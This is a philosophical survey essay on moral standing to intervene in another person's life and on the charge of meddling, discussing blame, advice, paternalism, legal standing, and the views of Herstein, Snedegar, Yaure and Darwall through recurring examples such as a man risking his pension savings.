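# Moral standing to intervene in another person's life and the charge of meddling

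## What is standing to intervene?

In moral philosophy, a person has standing to intervene in someone else's life if it is their place to do so, whether or not what they say is right. An intervention is any attempt to affect how another person lives, from asking a question to using physical force. Someone who intervenes in a matter that is not their business is meddling. Most philosophical work on standing is about blame, and much of that is about hypocrites. Philosophers have paid less attention to advice, warnings and well-meant interference, although people complain about these in the same words as they do about blame.

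People usually make the charge of meddling by saying "mind your own business". This is an odd answer to criticism because it doesn't dispute anything the critic said. Suppose a man tells a colleague that she works too much and hardly sees her children. She could reply that she sees them every evening, or that the family needs the money. If she tells him that it is none of his business, she leaves open whether she works too much, and she may well think she does. The philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed a similar reply, "Where do you get off criticizing me for that?", in *Casting the First Stone* (2006). Someone who says this denies that the critic has the right to make the criticism. Cohen points out, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), that the speaker neither affirms nor denies that the criticism is sound.

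In *Understanding Standing*, Herstein (2017) describes a young boy picking on another child in a park. A stranger picks the boy up and sets him down a few feet away, or shames him, lectures him about right and wrong, or orders him to stop. "You're not my father," says the boy, and his parents are angry with the stranger too. They agree that their son was behaving badly and that someone should have stopped him, but they think that was their job. Herstein also notes that people who suspect they lack standing often admit it in advance, with "I know it's none of my business, but…". They would have no reason to apologise if being right were enough to give them standing.

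So anyone thinking of intervening has three questions to ask: whether they are right, whether intervening is wise given the likely consequences, and whether it is their place. Any combination of answers is possible. The man may be right about his colleague's hours and still be unwise to raise them in a week when she fears for her job. Her husband surely has a better claim to bring the subject up, but he could be wrong about it or pick a bad moment.

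A lack of standing also does not always settle what a person should do. If the boy in the park were holding the other child's head under water, a stranger should stop him without first looking for the parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that people may perhaps ignore the usual conditions on blame when enough is at stake. It is unclear whether the danger in such emergencies gives the stranger standing or simply matters more than his lack of it.

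### Blame that fits and blame that is proper

Philosophers have distinguished most carefully between a fitting response and a proper one in their work on blame. Blame fits when its target is blameworthy, which means that she did the thing, it was wrong, and she has no excuse, such as that someone forced her or that she could not have known. Whether blame is also proper depends on whether it is morally right, or at least prudent, for this person to express it now. The distinction comes from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's work on the emotions. For example, a remark at a funeral may be funny, so that amusement fits it, but laughing out loud would still be wrong.

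Several things can make fitting blame improper. It can be out of proportion, as when someone ends a friendship over a forgotten birthday. It can rest on too little evidence, even if it turns out to be correct. The wrongdoer may already have reproached herself and begun to put things right, which leaves little for anyone to add. Standing differs from all of these because it concerns the blamer. Yaure (2025), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, compares the accuracy of blame to a court's verdict, its proportion to the sentence, and the blamer's standing to jurisdiction. A judge in Ohio may be right about a burglary in Kent and have the proper sentence in mind, but she has no jurisdiction to try the case.

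Three conditions on standing to blame turn up again and again in the literature:

- **The business condition:** the wrongdoing must be the blamer's business, which Yaure takes to mean that the blamer has a stake in it.
- **The non-hypocrisy condition:** the blamer must not be guilty, in the relevant way, of the fault she criticises, unless she has made a proper effort to correct it.
- **The non-complicity condition:** the blamer must not have had a hand in the very act she condemns, as an officer does who blames a soldier for carrying out the officer's own order, unless she has tried to make up for her part.

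The list of conditions for standing is not settled. As Yaure notes, Patrick Todd denies that the business condition concerns moral standing and treats complicity as a form of hypocrisy, while Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen would consider further failings, such as blaming without the facts. Philosophers also disagree about what standing is. It might be a right that one can lose, or a power over other people's reasons. Yaure thinks it is only indirect evidence of whether the blame is accurate and proportionate. To start with, it is enough to think of standing simply as eligibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends, following Linda Radzik. Some people are not eligible to give blame, just as some, such as small children, are not eligible to receive it. This leaves open why they are ineligible and what follows from that.

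### Standing in court and moral standing

Ethics probably took the word "standing" from the law. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must show a personal stake before the court will consider the merits of her complaint. She must show that she has suffered an injury or probably will, that the defendant's conduct is the likely cause, and that the ruling she wants would probably remedy the injury.

Strong conviction does not give a person standing to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion asked the courts to undo the government's relaxation of the rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that their objections were sincere but unanimously held that they lacked standing, because they neither prescribed nor used the drug and could not show that the relaxed rules had injured them. The Court also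 rejected the argument that they should be allowed to sue because perhaps nobody else could.

By contrast, the same court found standing in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026). Illinois counts postal votes that arrive up to two weeks after election day if they are postmarked or certified by that day. Michael Bost, a congressman, argued that federal law forbids this, but the lower courts dismissed his suit for lack of standing. The Supreme Court held that a candidate has a personal stake in the rules for counting votes in his own election. It let the suit proceed without deciding whether counting the late votes was lawful. The Court said a plaintiff must be able to answer a basic question that an irritated neighbour might also ask: "What's it to you?"

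The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that one can decide whether a complaint is someone's to bring without deciding whether it is sound. It is weaker in other respects. If people followed the legal rule in ordinary life, hardly anyone except the victim could blame a wrongdoer, and a murderer's neighbours could not condemn the murder. Courts also have reasons to be strict that don't apply in ordinary moral life. They have limited time, and American judges use standing to keep out of quarrels that belong to the elected branches of government. It is also far from obvious that only a stake can make a matter one's business. The parents in the park can tell their son off for bullying even if they haven't suffered from it, and being his parents seems to be enough to give them that standing.

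A second use of the word causes more confusion, because it too belongs to ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. An animal has moral status if there is some moral reason to spare it suffering for its own sake. Many writers call this "moral standing", and *What is sentience?* uses the two terms interchangeably. But a newborn baby has moral status and no standing to intervene in anyone's life. The stranger in the park has the same moral status as the parents, and they still object that it was not his place to intervene. A person can also have standing on one subject but not another, or with a brother but not with the brother's wife, while their moral status stays the same. From here on, "standing" means only standing to intervene.

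### From asking to stopping

Blame is only one way of intervening, and often not the most likely. Suppose a man of sixty plans to put his pension savings into a restaurant that a friend is about to open. Someone who thinks this is a mistake could do any of the following.

- **Ask:** has he seen the restaurant's accounts?
- **Inform:** tell him that the last two restaurants at that address closed within a year.
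- **Advise:** recommend that he put in less, by pointing to a reason he already has, such as that he will not be able to earn the money again.
- **Urge:** beg him not to do it.
- **Blame:** tell him that he is being selfish, since his wife will have to live on that money too.
- **Go round his judgement:** ring the friend and quietly persuade her to turn the money down.
- **Stop him:** take the transfer form and refuse to give it back.

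These can't be neatly ranked from mild to severe. The question "Does your wife know about this?" could easily sting more than a page of advice. People also do several of these things at once.

A speaker's standing matters more when they urge someone to act than when they advise them. Herstein's account of standing is mainly about directives, which are speech acts, such as orders, requests and pleas, that the speaker intends to be themselves reasons for the hearer to act. When an audience shouts for an encore, for example, the shouting gives the performer a new reason to play on. An adviser instead points to reasons that would exist even if the adviser had said nothing. A hearer may deflect a directive, which means setting it aside because of who is speaking, without weighing its merits. The failure of two earlier restaurants is harder to set aside in this way, since it bears on the restaurant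 plan no matter who mentions it.

Directives may not be the only remarks that can be meddlesome. Snedegar (2024), in *Meddlesome Blame and Negotiating Standing*, writes mainly about blaming wrongdoers to their face, as when a mere acquaintance scolds someone's teenage son for snapping at a parent over a curfew. But Snedegar holds that much of the case against such blame rests on privacy and intimacy, and therefore also applies to meddlesome advice and questions. This is plausible, since plenty of people have resented being asked when they mean to have children, even though nobody was telling them to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, however, that answers about blame do not automatically hold for other responses to a person's failings.

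Bypassing the man's judgement and stopping him also raise the issue of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism proposes that one person acts paternalistically towards another if the act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, the other has not consented to it, and the only motive is a belief that it will make the other better off or keep them from becoming worse off. *Internal and External Paternalism* gives a broader definition that also includes interference with a person's decision-making. This definition plainly covers the telephone call to the friend, which removes the option the man wanted but otherwise leaves him free to do as he likes with his money.

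Paternalism and meddling often occur together, but they are different faults. Whether an act is paternalistic depends largely on its motive, and whether it is meddling depends on whose business the matter is. If the stranger in the park steps in for the sake of the child whom the boy is tormenting, he is not being paternalistic towards the boy, but the parents may still accuse him of meddling. A wife who pours away her husband's whisky because a doctor has warned him about his liver is acting paternalistically, yet few people would tell her that his health is none of her business. He can fairly object to what she did, though on grounds other than meddling.

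### Four people and the pension savings

Four people have heard about the restaurant, and each is thinking of speaking up, though the man has not asked any of them. Suppose all four are right that he will probably lose most of the money, so nobody can dismiss them for misjudging the plan.

His sister has known him all his life, and he has turned to her in trouble before. She could claim that stepping in is part of being a sister. She could add that she has something to lose herself, because he will probably turn to her again if the money goes. He could answer that he is sixty years old and that the two of them have never discussed money.

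The neighbour heard about the plan over the garden fence. He likes the man, but they are not close, he knows no more about restaurants than anyone else, and he will lose nothing if the place fails. His only grounds for intervening are that he sees someone about to come to harm and that a decent person does not just watch.

The accountant has never met the man and heard the story from a mutual acquaintance. She has gone through the books of dozens of small restaurants and knows better than any of the others how this is likely to end. She might well wonder why being a stranger should matter, since the figures would be the same if she were his oldest friend.

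The cousin put his own savings into a friend's bar some years ago and lost nearly all of them. He is family, though less close than the sister, and he can claim to know from experience what the others have only observed. But the man can also tell him, more easily than he can tell the others, that he did exactly the same thing.

Whether each of them has standing could depend on the intervention. The sister might have standing to plead with her brother but not to ring his friend behind his back. The neighbour might be free to ask how the plan is going, but overstep by offering an opinion on it.

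## What does a person without standing lose?

Suppose the neighbour does overstep. He tells the man that the last two restaurants at that address closed within a year, which the man did not know. He begs him to leave his savings where they are, then calls him selfish because his wife will have to live on that money too. The neighbour is right on every point, but none of it is his business, whereas the sister could properly have said the same things. Philosophers disagree about what the sister has that the neighbour lacks, and so they also disagree about how the man may respond to what the neighbour said.

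### Setting an order aside

Herstein starts from three everyday practices in which people dismiss an intervention without considering its merits. People who reply "you too" point to the intervener's own record. If the emperor Caligula urged his nephew Nero to govern better, Nero could tell him to shut up, though he would have to listen to the same words from his tutor Seneca. People who reply "mind your own business" object that the intervener is an outsider or has no stake in the matter. Even if Britain ought to abolish its monarchy, the British government could ignore a French campaign for abolition, but it could not so easily ignore one by the Scottish Parliament. People who reply "know your place" object that the intervener lacks the status the intervention requires. Some criticisms are acceptable only from a friend, a relative or a member of the same ethnic group, whether or not that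 person has anything at stake.

The stranger in the park lacks a parent's status, and his concern for the other child does not make up for that lack. In ordinary speech, people would accuse both the stranger and the French government of meddling.

A directive is meant to give someone a new reason to act. Someone who asks a friend for a favour wants the friend to do it at least partly because of the request, which may be why it can hurt when the friend makes it plain that he was going to do it anyway. Likewise, if the stranger orders the boy to stop, he is trying to add a reason to those the boy already has. When the boy replies "You're not my father", he sets aside only that new reason. The other child was unhappy before the order, and the boy has to take that into account whoever mentions it.

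The stranger's other options fit this account less well. A lecture about right and wrong mostly points to reasons the boy already had. Herstein believes that his account extends to reasons for belief, but he doesn't work this out, and it is hard to see what could entitle the boy to ignore a true explanation of why bullying is wrong. If the stranger shames him, the boy may refuse to feel ashamed just because a stranger tells him to, although he has good reason to be. If the stranger picks him up and sets him down a few feet away, the boy has no order to disregard and can only complain.

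Herstein warns that people abuse these practices to escape every reason against what they are doing. The boy would do this if he said "You're not my father" and went straight back to tormenting the other child. The mistake is easy to make because a speaker can use a single remark both to point out existing reasons and to try to create a new one. To condemn someone is to assert that they acted wrongly, express anger about it and demand that they stop, and only the demand can be deflected. Tognazzini, in *On Losing One's Moral Voice*, recalls telling his partner about the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people ought to give away a lot of their money. She asked how much Singer gives away. At first Tognazzini thought her question was beside the point, because he had taken the conclusion as a claim about what reasons people have. But she had heard an accusation, and he came to think that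 her question was a fair reply to one.

### Four models of deflection

It is still puzzling how anyone could be entitled to ignore a genuine reason. Herstein compares four explanations of what happens when someone issues a directive without standing:

- **Invalidation:** the speaker fails to create a reason at all.
- **Competition:** the speaker creates a reason, but the meddling or hypocrisy is a reason against acting on it, and may outweigh it.
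- **Alteration:** the speaker creates only a weaker kind of reason, which counts in favour of an action without requiring it.
- **Exclusion:** the speaker creates an ordinary reason, and the hearer has permission to leave it out of account.

Most people would probably choose invalidation, and Herstein finds it implicit in much of the literature. His main argument against it concerns parents who smoke and plead with their grown-up daughter not to start. She could answer "you too", but she could also overlook their hypocrisy and decide not to smoke because they asked her, without being irrational. If their plea had created no reason, she would be acting on a reason that didn't exist.

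To answer the objection that the daughter is really acting to spare her parents distress, Herstein gives her a twin sister who also wants to smoke. The parents worry equally about both daughters but plead with only one. Given how much each daughter would enjoy smoking and the independence it stands for, the parents' worry alone does not oblige either to abstain, but worry and a request together would. If the daughter who was asked chooses to overlook the hypocrisy, she can sensibly think that she now has an obligation her twin lacks. According to the invalidation model, she is wrong because the request gave her no further reason to abstain.

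The opponent might then suggest that the daughter makes the request valid by choosing to overlook the hypocrisy. Herstein replies that this reverses the order, since people overlook a mother's or a good friend's lack of standing because they already feel the force of her request.

Herstein's second argument is less convincing. Suppose the daughter takes up smoking after all. Herstein thinks that she should at least smoke low-nicotine cigarettes and not smoke in front of her parents, and that their hypocrisy does not release her from these lesser obligations. He concludes that their original request must have had some force. But concern for her own health and tact would explain both obligations just as well.

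A different problem for the competition model is that people don't seem to weigh anything. Suppose a friend who never gives anyone a lift asks for a lift to the airport. One can tell her that she is in no position to ask without first working out how strong her request is. If people were weighing, a close friend's request would survive her hypocrisy more often than a distant friend's, yet one seems equally able to answer either with "look who's asking". Weighing would also leave one no choice, since one would have to do whatever the stronger reasons required.

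Alteration does better because it leaves the choice open. Jonathan Dancy, for example, holds that some reasons are merely "enticing", in that they make an option attractive without making it something one ought to do. But people who overlook a lack of standing often feel obliged, rather than just tempted, to do as they were asked. Herstein wants to tell the daughter that she may ignore her parents but mustn't, and the "mustn't" would be hard to explain if their plea were merely enticing.

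His own choice is exclusion, which relies on Joseph Raz's idea of reasons about reasons. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend at the pub and then receives a more appealing invitation to dinner. Her promise is a reason to leave the attractions of the dinner out of her deliberations, so it does not have to outweigh them. A lack of standing works similarly, but it only permits the hearer to leave something out, whereas a promise requires it. The daughter may disregard her parents' plea, but if she considers it, it has its full weight.

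So a directive can be valid even though the hearer is free to disregard it. Herstein accepts the surprising consequence that citizens might be permitted to disregard a command from a legitimate government with authority over them if it lacked standing to give that command. He suggests that the practice of disregarding directives for lack of standing protects autonomy, privacy and valuable relationships, among other things, though it means people sometimes ignore good reasons. He does not claim to have shown that the practice is justified.

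The case for exclusion is strongest for parents and good friends, the people in Herstein's own examples. They can normally give us reasons by asking, so it makes sense that their requests keep some force when they lack standing. It is less clear that a stranger's orders had any force to begin with. Tognazzini reached a conclusion very similar to Herstein's, but on this point he is closer to invalidation. He thinks that hypocrites who blame others try to create a reason and fail, and he is hopeful that the same is true of meddlers. He quotes Gary Watson's example of someone who orders another person not to park on the public street outside his house. There may be good reasons not to park there, but the order isn't one of them. Perhaps exclusion is right about people whose requests usually give us reasons, and invalidation is right about everyone else.

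The man with the pension savings does not need to settle this, because under both models he may give no weight to the neighbour's begging but may not ignore what he has learned about the two restaurants.

### A right to blame

Herstein focuses mainly on what the hearer may do. Other philosophers begin with the speaker and say that someone without standing has no right to blame. "Right" here can mean a freedom, so that the blamer has no duty to keep quiet, or a claim to an answer from the person blamed. Someone could have the freedom without the claim. For example, a train passenger may be free to tell a man that he was rude to the guard, even if he doesn't owe her an explanation.

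In James Edwards's account, *Standing to Hold Responsible* (2019), a person without standing mainly loses the claim to a reply. He argues that to blame someone is to accuse them and to demand that they address the accusation on its merits, by admitting or denying it. Someone who answers "You're a hypocrite", or says nothing, implicitly denies that they owe the accuser such a reply. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen similarly holds that to lack standing is to lack the moral authority to demand a response to the blame.

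Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue that hypocrites forfeit the right to blame. They hold that everyone's right to blame rests on the moral equality of persons, a principle that people disregard when they make exceptions of themselves. This does not explain what is wrong with the neighbour, who may never have made an exception of himself. If he has no right to call the man selfish, he never had one to lose. Fritz and Miller also say that a lack of standing weighs heavily against blaming someone, but that blame may still be appropriate.

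If the neighbour lacks the freedom to blame, he wrongs the man by calling him selfish, even though the charge is true. If he lacks only the claim, he does the man no wrong, but the man need not defend himself or even reply. Either way, the evidence about the restaurants does not change, because these rights concern what people may do to and demand of one another. The man could refuse to speak to his neighbour and still look up the address.

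### A demand for remorse

Snedegar argues in *Dismissing Blame* that Herstein is mistaken about what people dismiss. If blame gave a wrongdoer a new reason to apologise, as Herstein holds, then a wrongdoer who ignored that reason would be dismissing the blame. But good people apologise because they have hurt someone, and it would be rather odd to apologise to the victim because a third party had complained. Suppose two people are blamed for the same kind of wrong. One says that she feels terrible and is on her way to apologise. The other says that he will apologise too, but certainly not because this critic, of all people, has told him to. The blame motivates neither of them, but only the second has dismissed it.

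In Snedegar's view, the second person is refusing to show remorse to the critic, though he may well feel it and may show it to the person he hurt. Hostile blame includes a demand that he also express his remorse to the blamer, for instance by lowering his eyes or speaking in the tone of a sincere apology. Coolly reporting the remorse isn't enough. Nobody owes a blamer this expression before being blamed, whereas the duties to feel remorse and make amends already exist by then.

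Denying blame is therefore different from dismissing it. Snedegar illustrates the difference with a cleaner in a grocery shop. If the manager mistakes her for a shelf-stocker and tells her to fill the shelves, she can explain that this isn't her job. Cleaning the floor is her job, and the floor may be filthy, but if a cashier orders her to clean it, she can still refuse the order because the cashier isn't her boss.

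In *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame*, Snedegar argues that a blamer needs standing to demand remorse because of the power that remorse would give him. People who apologise let the victim decide whether to forgive them. Similarly, someone who shows remorse because a blamer demands it lets the blamer decide whether to go on holding the wrong against them. A meddler has no claim to that power because he was never part of the group in which the wrong took place. The man may have to make peace with his wife about the savings, but he does not need the neighbour to accept him back.

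This is a plausible account of the neighbour's last remark, the one about selfishness, but it explains less about the other two. Snedegar says that gentle criticism usually does not demand remorse, so it is a mistake to dismiss it for lack of standing. If the neighbour had merely mentioned the two closures in a friendly way, there would have been no demand for remorse to dismiss. Yet kindly meant questions and advice can surely be meddlesome too. Perhaps they are objectionable only because they intrude, not because they demand anything. In that case a meddlesome adviser and a meddlesome blamer lack different things, even though people say "mind your own business" to both.

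### More reason to stay silent

Some philosophers doubt that there is any standing to lose. Macalester Bell, in *The Standing to Blame* (2013), argues that people who challenge a critic's standing make the familiar mistake of rejecting what someone says because of who they are. A critic's faults need not make the criticism inappropriate. For example, a friend who reproaches someone for giving up on an exercise plan may be wrong to be so overbearing, but her reproach may still be appropriate if it comes from real concern. Bell points out that even a flawed person's blame can teach wrongdoers something and keep the blamer from condoning the wrong. If Bell is right, the man should listen to his neighbour rather than ask why it is the neighbour's business.

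Tognazzini agrees that we can learn much from flawed critics but thinks Bell has misunderstood the complaint. People who make it dismiss the blamer, not what the blamer says. They may accept that they have to answer for what they did and deny only that they have to answer to this person. This is a good reply, and it narrows the disagreement to whether the man owes the neighbour a hearing, since Bell and her opponents can agree that he should take the closures seriously.

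On Matt King's simpler account, a charge of meddling shows at most that blaming was unjustified in that particular case, because the meddler had more reason to stay silent. It does not show that the blamer has no right to blame. King's *Attending to Blame* (2020) argues that to blame is to attend to something, and that meddlers and hypocrites attend to the wrong things. Someone who is always late and complains when a friend is late for coffee ought to be thinking about her own lateness. Likewise, the neighbour presumably has affairs of his own that he should be attending to.

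King also argues against the rights account. A person may have no claim to a response and still do nothing wrong in seeking one. Passers-by don't owe anyone the time, for example, but anyone may ask them for it. So those who think that the neighbour wronged the man must show that the neighbour had a duty to keep quiet, not just that the man owes the neighbour no answer. But the obvious reasons for keeping quiet, such as the risk of embarrassing the man or of getting the facts wrong, seem to be ordinary considerations whose strength varies from case to case.

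This view's greatest strength is that it handles emergencies easily. If the boy were holding the other child's head under water, the stranger would have overwhelming reason to pull him off, and nobody would need to ask about the stranger's standing. Likewise, the neighbour is right to say what he knows if it is useful enough, and the man then has no grounds for complaint.

The sceptic has a harder time explaining why the man can refuse to answer further questions. Suppose the neighbour was justified in speaking and the man is glad he did. The neighbour then asks what the man's wife thinks of the plan and whether the couple have quarrelled about it. The man can surely decline to discuss his marriage without first showing that the neighbour has, on balance, more reason not to ask. King may be able to allow for this because, as Snedegar notes, he does not explicitly deny that blamers can have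 a claim to a response, or that they can lose it. But having such a claim is very close to what Edwards means by standing, so part of the dispute may be about the word "standing".

Defenders of standing also have to answer the complaint that philosophers who use the term have been maddeningly unclear about what it means. Linda Radzik's *Standing and Accountability* responds with a deliberately thin account. In *Privacy and the Standing to Hold Responsible* (2023), she argues that meddling and the norms of privacy show why the concept is useful. Defenders seem right to look there, since the man's marriage is private even if the neighbour has good reasons for asking about it.

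### Standing as evidence

Yaure also denies that standing is a separate status that people have or lack, but he thinks it is often sensible to argue about it. He imagines a man on his porch who hears the couple next door arguing because the rubbish did not go out, and announces which of them is to blame. The accused spouse says it is none of his business. She may well mean that he has no idea how they divide the chores or what happened that morning. Her reply is about his standing, but it gives him a reason to doubt his verdict. It is often easier to agree that someone is an outsider than to agree about who was in the wrong, so people argue about the first question to make progress on the second.

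To test this, Yaure describes an outsider whose blame is accurate and in proportion to the wrong. A student of politics who knows the inner workings of a foreign party and has a large social media following publicly blames the party's leader for unfairly denying a popular member a prestigious post. The student has no stake in the affair. Yaure does not find it obvious that the student has done anything inappropriate, and he cannot see what the student would learn from being told that it is none of his business.

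For the man with the pension savings, this means that "none of your business" is a reason to be cautious about what the neighbour says. The neighbour may not know that the wife has a good pension of her own, or that she suggested the restaurant. Once the man has checked and found that the neighbour is right, he no longer has that reason for caution. Yaure thinks some meddlers are wrong to pry into private matters to form their opinions, but this criticism doesn't apply to the neighbour, who heard about the plan over the fence.

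*Blame's Topography* (Reis-Dennis 2025) also traces some failures of standing to inaccuracy, but locates the error in the blamer's picture of himself. A newly married husband puts off writing his half of the thank-you notes for months, then finds that his wife has not started hers. If he is righteously indignant, he looks down on her as if he were morally above her. He is not, so she may discount his indignation. This explains well what is wrong with blame from people who have done the same thing, but it does not obviously apply to meddlers. Even if the neighbour has been prudent with money all his life, the man can still tell him to mind his own business.

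The parents in the park are a difficulty for Yaure because they agree with the stranger about their son's behaviour and are still angry. Yaure could say that the stranger's response was disproportionate. He says something similar about the student of politics, whose blame would become disproportionate if he demanded that the party leader answer to him personally. But that demand is wrong because the leader doesn't have to answer to the student, however serious the wrong was. Other philosophers mean this when they say that a blamer lacks standing, so Yaure seems to have brought standing back under the name of proportion. The parents and the stranger could also still argue about whose place it was to stop the boy, while agreeing completely about what he had done. The stranger could say that he was the only adult nearby, and the parents could reply that they were on the next bench and he should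 have called them over.

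## Does everyone have the authority to make moral demands on everyone else?

The stranger in the park could also answer the parents more boldly, by saying that cruelty to a child is everyone's business, so it doesn't matter that he isn't the boy's father or that the parents were on the next bench. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall has a theory that seems to support him. *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) argues that moral obligations are by nature things that people have the authority to demand of one another.

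### Two reasons to move a foot

Suppose a man on a bus is standing on a woman's foot. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) compares two ways she could give him a reason to get off her foot.

She could get him, perhaps with only a grimace, to see that she is in pain and to want the pain to stop. His reason for moving is then that the pain is bad. Any other passenger who could pull him away has the same reason to act, and the man has it only because he is well placed to help.

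Or she could demand that he move. She might do this as the person whose foot it is, as a member of a moral community that expects people to keep off one another's feet, or as both. Her demand gives him a reason that is addressed to him in particular, because it concerns what he is doing to someone else. He can accept this reason only if he accepts her authority to demand that he move, and then he must also accept that she can complain if he doesn't. Darwall calls reasons like this "second-personal" because they depend on what one person can claim from another whom she addresses as "you".

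Darwall also imagines a man who takes great care not to step on other people's feet, and thinks no rule is more important, but denies that he is accountable to anyone, even God, for following it. This man cannot consistently believe that others have a right that he not step on their feet, and Darwall thinks he cannot believe he is morally obliged not to do so either.

A requirement can apply to someone even if nobody else has the authority to enforce it. In logic, for example, people ought not to contradict what follows from things they know, but normally nobody has standing to demand that they reason better. Two people can acquire that standing with each other, for instance when they are trying to work something out together.

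### Four linked ideas

Darwall defines four ideas in terms of one another:

- **Claim:** a valid claim or demand is one that the speaker has the authority to make on the hearer. It gives the hearer a second-personal reason to comply.
- **Authority:** one person has authority over another if the second has a second-personal reason to comply with the first's valid claims and is accountable to the first for doing so.
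- **Accountability:** one person is accountable to another if the other has the authority to make valid claims on them.
- **Second-personal reason:** a reason that consists in, or comes from, a valid claim by someone with authority, and that makes the hearer accountable for complying.

Darwall makes the definitions circular on purpose, because he thinks nobody can reach any of these ideas from facts about pain, welfare or good outcomes alone. If he is right, the neighbour could be able to save the man's pension without having the authority to demand anything of him.

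However, the circle does not show who has authority over whom. Tognazzini recalls that when his four-year-old daughter would not finish her dinner, her parents told her that everyone has to eat their asparagus. "Even the neighbors?" she asked. Her parents can sometimes give her "because we say so" as a reason to do something, but they cannot give the neighbors that reason, and the definitions alone do not explain the difference.

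Darwall bases the authority to make moral demands on his view of obligation. Following John Stuart Mill, he holds that an act is wrong only if a person who did it without an excuse would be to blame. Giving a kidney to a stranger may be morally recommended, but it is not a duty if nobody can demand it. The moral community can demand whatever is a duty, and Darwall includes in that community everyone who can hold themselves and others to account.

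### What a sergeant has to assume

A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups has an authority that the private lacks. Darwall argues that she must nevertheless assume that they share a more basic authority. She holds the private answerable for doing the push-ups, rather than merely wanting them done, and this makes sense only if he can recognise her authority and do them for that reason. If he refuses without an excuse, she will think that he is to blame and that he should be able to see this himself. So she has to regard him as someone who can make the same demand of himself.

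The sergeant must also distinguish between ordering the soldier to do push-ups and forcing him to do them. If she is entitled to put disobedient soldiers in detention, she may remind him that she can. If she lacked that authority and used the same threat to get the push-ups, she would wrong him. Darwall concludes that anyone who makes a demand of another person must assume that both are free and rational, and that each can hold the other to account. Any special authority, such as a sergeant's, must be one that the people under it could reasonably accept.

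The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. It is hard to see how anyone could hold a person responsible for ignoring a reason he could not grasp. But the private might be able to hold himself to an order without being entitled to demand anything of the sergeant. The detention example supports Darwall, since most people would agree that the private could complain about an unauthorised threat, but a sergeant who thought privates had no claims on her would probably disagree.

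### Every person and every misdeed

If the moral community can demand that people do their duty, and everyone belongs to it, then nobody seems to need a special reason to get involved. Radzik (2011), in *On Minding Your Own Business*, objects that Darwall's theory therefore entitles everyone to sanction every wrongdoer for every misdeed. This is hard to accept, even though a social sanction can be as mild as a rebuke or a snub. Suppose the man with the pension savings promised his wife never to touch them without asking her, then broke the promise. On this reading, the accountant, who has never met either of them, would be entitled to rebuke him.

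Radzik does not reject everything in Darwall's theory. As Borman (2024), in *Validity, Standing, Community*, explains, she agrees that a sanction offers the wrongdoer a reason of the form "because I say so", but denies that everyone has the authority to give such reasons. She defends a set of principles for separating the people who may sanction from those who may not. In a passage that Snedegar quotes, she admits that people are often unsure what is their business, and lists some of the things they puzzle over:

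- how serious the wrong is
- how close they are to the victim and to the wrongdoer
- whether other bystanders are closer.

These considerations give sensible results. The sister has a better claim than the neighbour to reproach the man for breaking his promise, and the accountant has hardly any. If he had hit his wife, the wrong would be serious enough for the neighbour, and perhaps the accountant, to reproach him too. The parents in the park can appeal to the last item on the list, since they were much closer to the boy than the stranger was. Neither the list nor ordinary opinion settles how serious a wrong must be before an outsider may speak.

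Borman supports the view that this authority is limited with a case in which the philosopher R. Jay Wallace sends Robert Mugabe, then the ruler of Zimbabwe, an outraged letter about his treatment of dissidents. Mugabe would have good reasons to change his ways, but Wallace's demand would not be one of them. A complaint from the dissidents themselves could have that kind of authority. Similarly, if Borman takes offence at a comedy routine on behalf of a group he doesn't belong to, it seems reasonable for its members to overrule him.

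### Speaking for the community

Darwall can reply that the victim and the outsider have different kinds of authority. *Civil Recourse as Mutual Accountability* (Darwall and Darwall, 2011) calls the victim's authority "individual". Only the wife can decide whether to complain about the broken promise, ask for an apology or forgive her husband. Everyone else has only "representative" authority, which they exercise as members of the moral community rather than on their own behalf. When they blame the man, they second a demand that the community already makes of him.

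This deals with Wallace's letter quite well. Darwall can agree that Wallace's say-so gives Mugabe no new reason, because Wallace is only adding his voice. It explains less well why the sister has a better claim to speak than the accountant, since neither was the victim. Darwall and Darwall allow that people with a special relation to the victim may have some standing in matters of forgiveness, but they don't explain where that standing comes from.

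Another reply separates having authority from having a proper occasion to use it. Darwall and Darwall say in a note that people who feel blame toward someone presuppose representative authority, but that who may express blame publicly is a further moral question. Similarly, criminal law treats burglary as an offence against the whole community, but officials prosecute the burglar in its name, and his neighbours may not try him themselves. One could likewise say that the community normally leaves it to parents to tell off their children.

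Radzik's later work partly supports this reply. *On the Virtue of Minding Our Own Business* (Radzik 2012) describes a virtue of intervening only at the right time, in the right manner and to the right degree, which people would need even if they had full authority to blame. But Radzik also thinks that people sometimes hold back because they recognise that they have no authority. For example, the lords and ladies of a manor house may refrain from moralising to their servants because they understand that employing people does not give them moral authority over them.

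The second reply blocks Radzik's conclusion, but it has a serious drawback. If the authority that everyone shares covers only the blame they feel, having it doesn't settle whether the stranger may say anything to the boy. The parents could grant that the stranger has this authority and still tell him to leave their son alone.

Borman doubts that there is a single moral community for anyone to represent. He thinks a community requires people to acknowledge each other's rights and duties, which a committed neo-Nazi refuses to do. On his view, other people may have obligations about how they treat the neo-Nazi, but they don't owe these to him, and he owes them nothing. An awkward result is that people could avoid owing their victims anything by refusing to recognise them. Darwall's test seems better here because it depends on what a person could reasonably be expected to accept rather than what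 he does accept.

### Why hypocrites lose authority

Darwall's theory has also been used to explain what is wrong with hypocritical blame. Piovarchy (2020), in *Hypocrisy, Standing to Blame and Second‐Personal Authority*, treats standing as a status that gives people a normative power, not simply a moral permission. A normative power is the ability to change other people's duties and permissions by an act such as consenting, inviting or refusing. For example, a woman can make it permissible for a hairdresser to cut her hair by agreeing to it, but a passer-by can't do so on her behalf.

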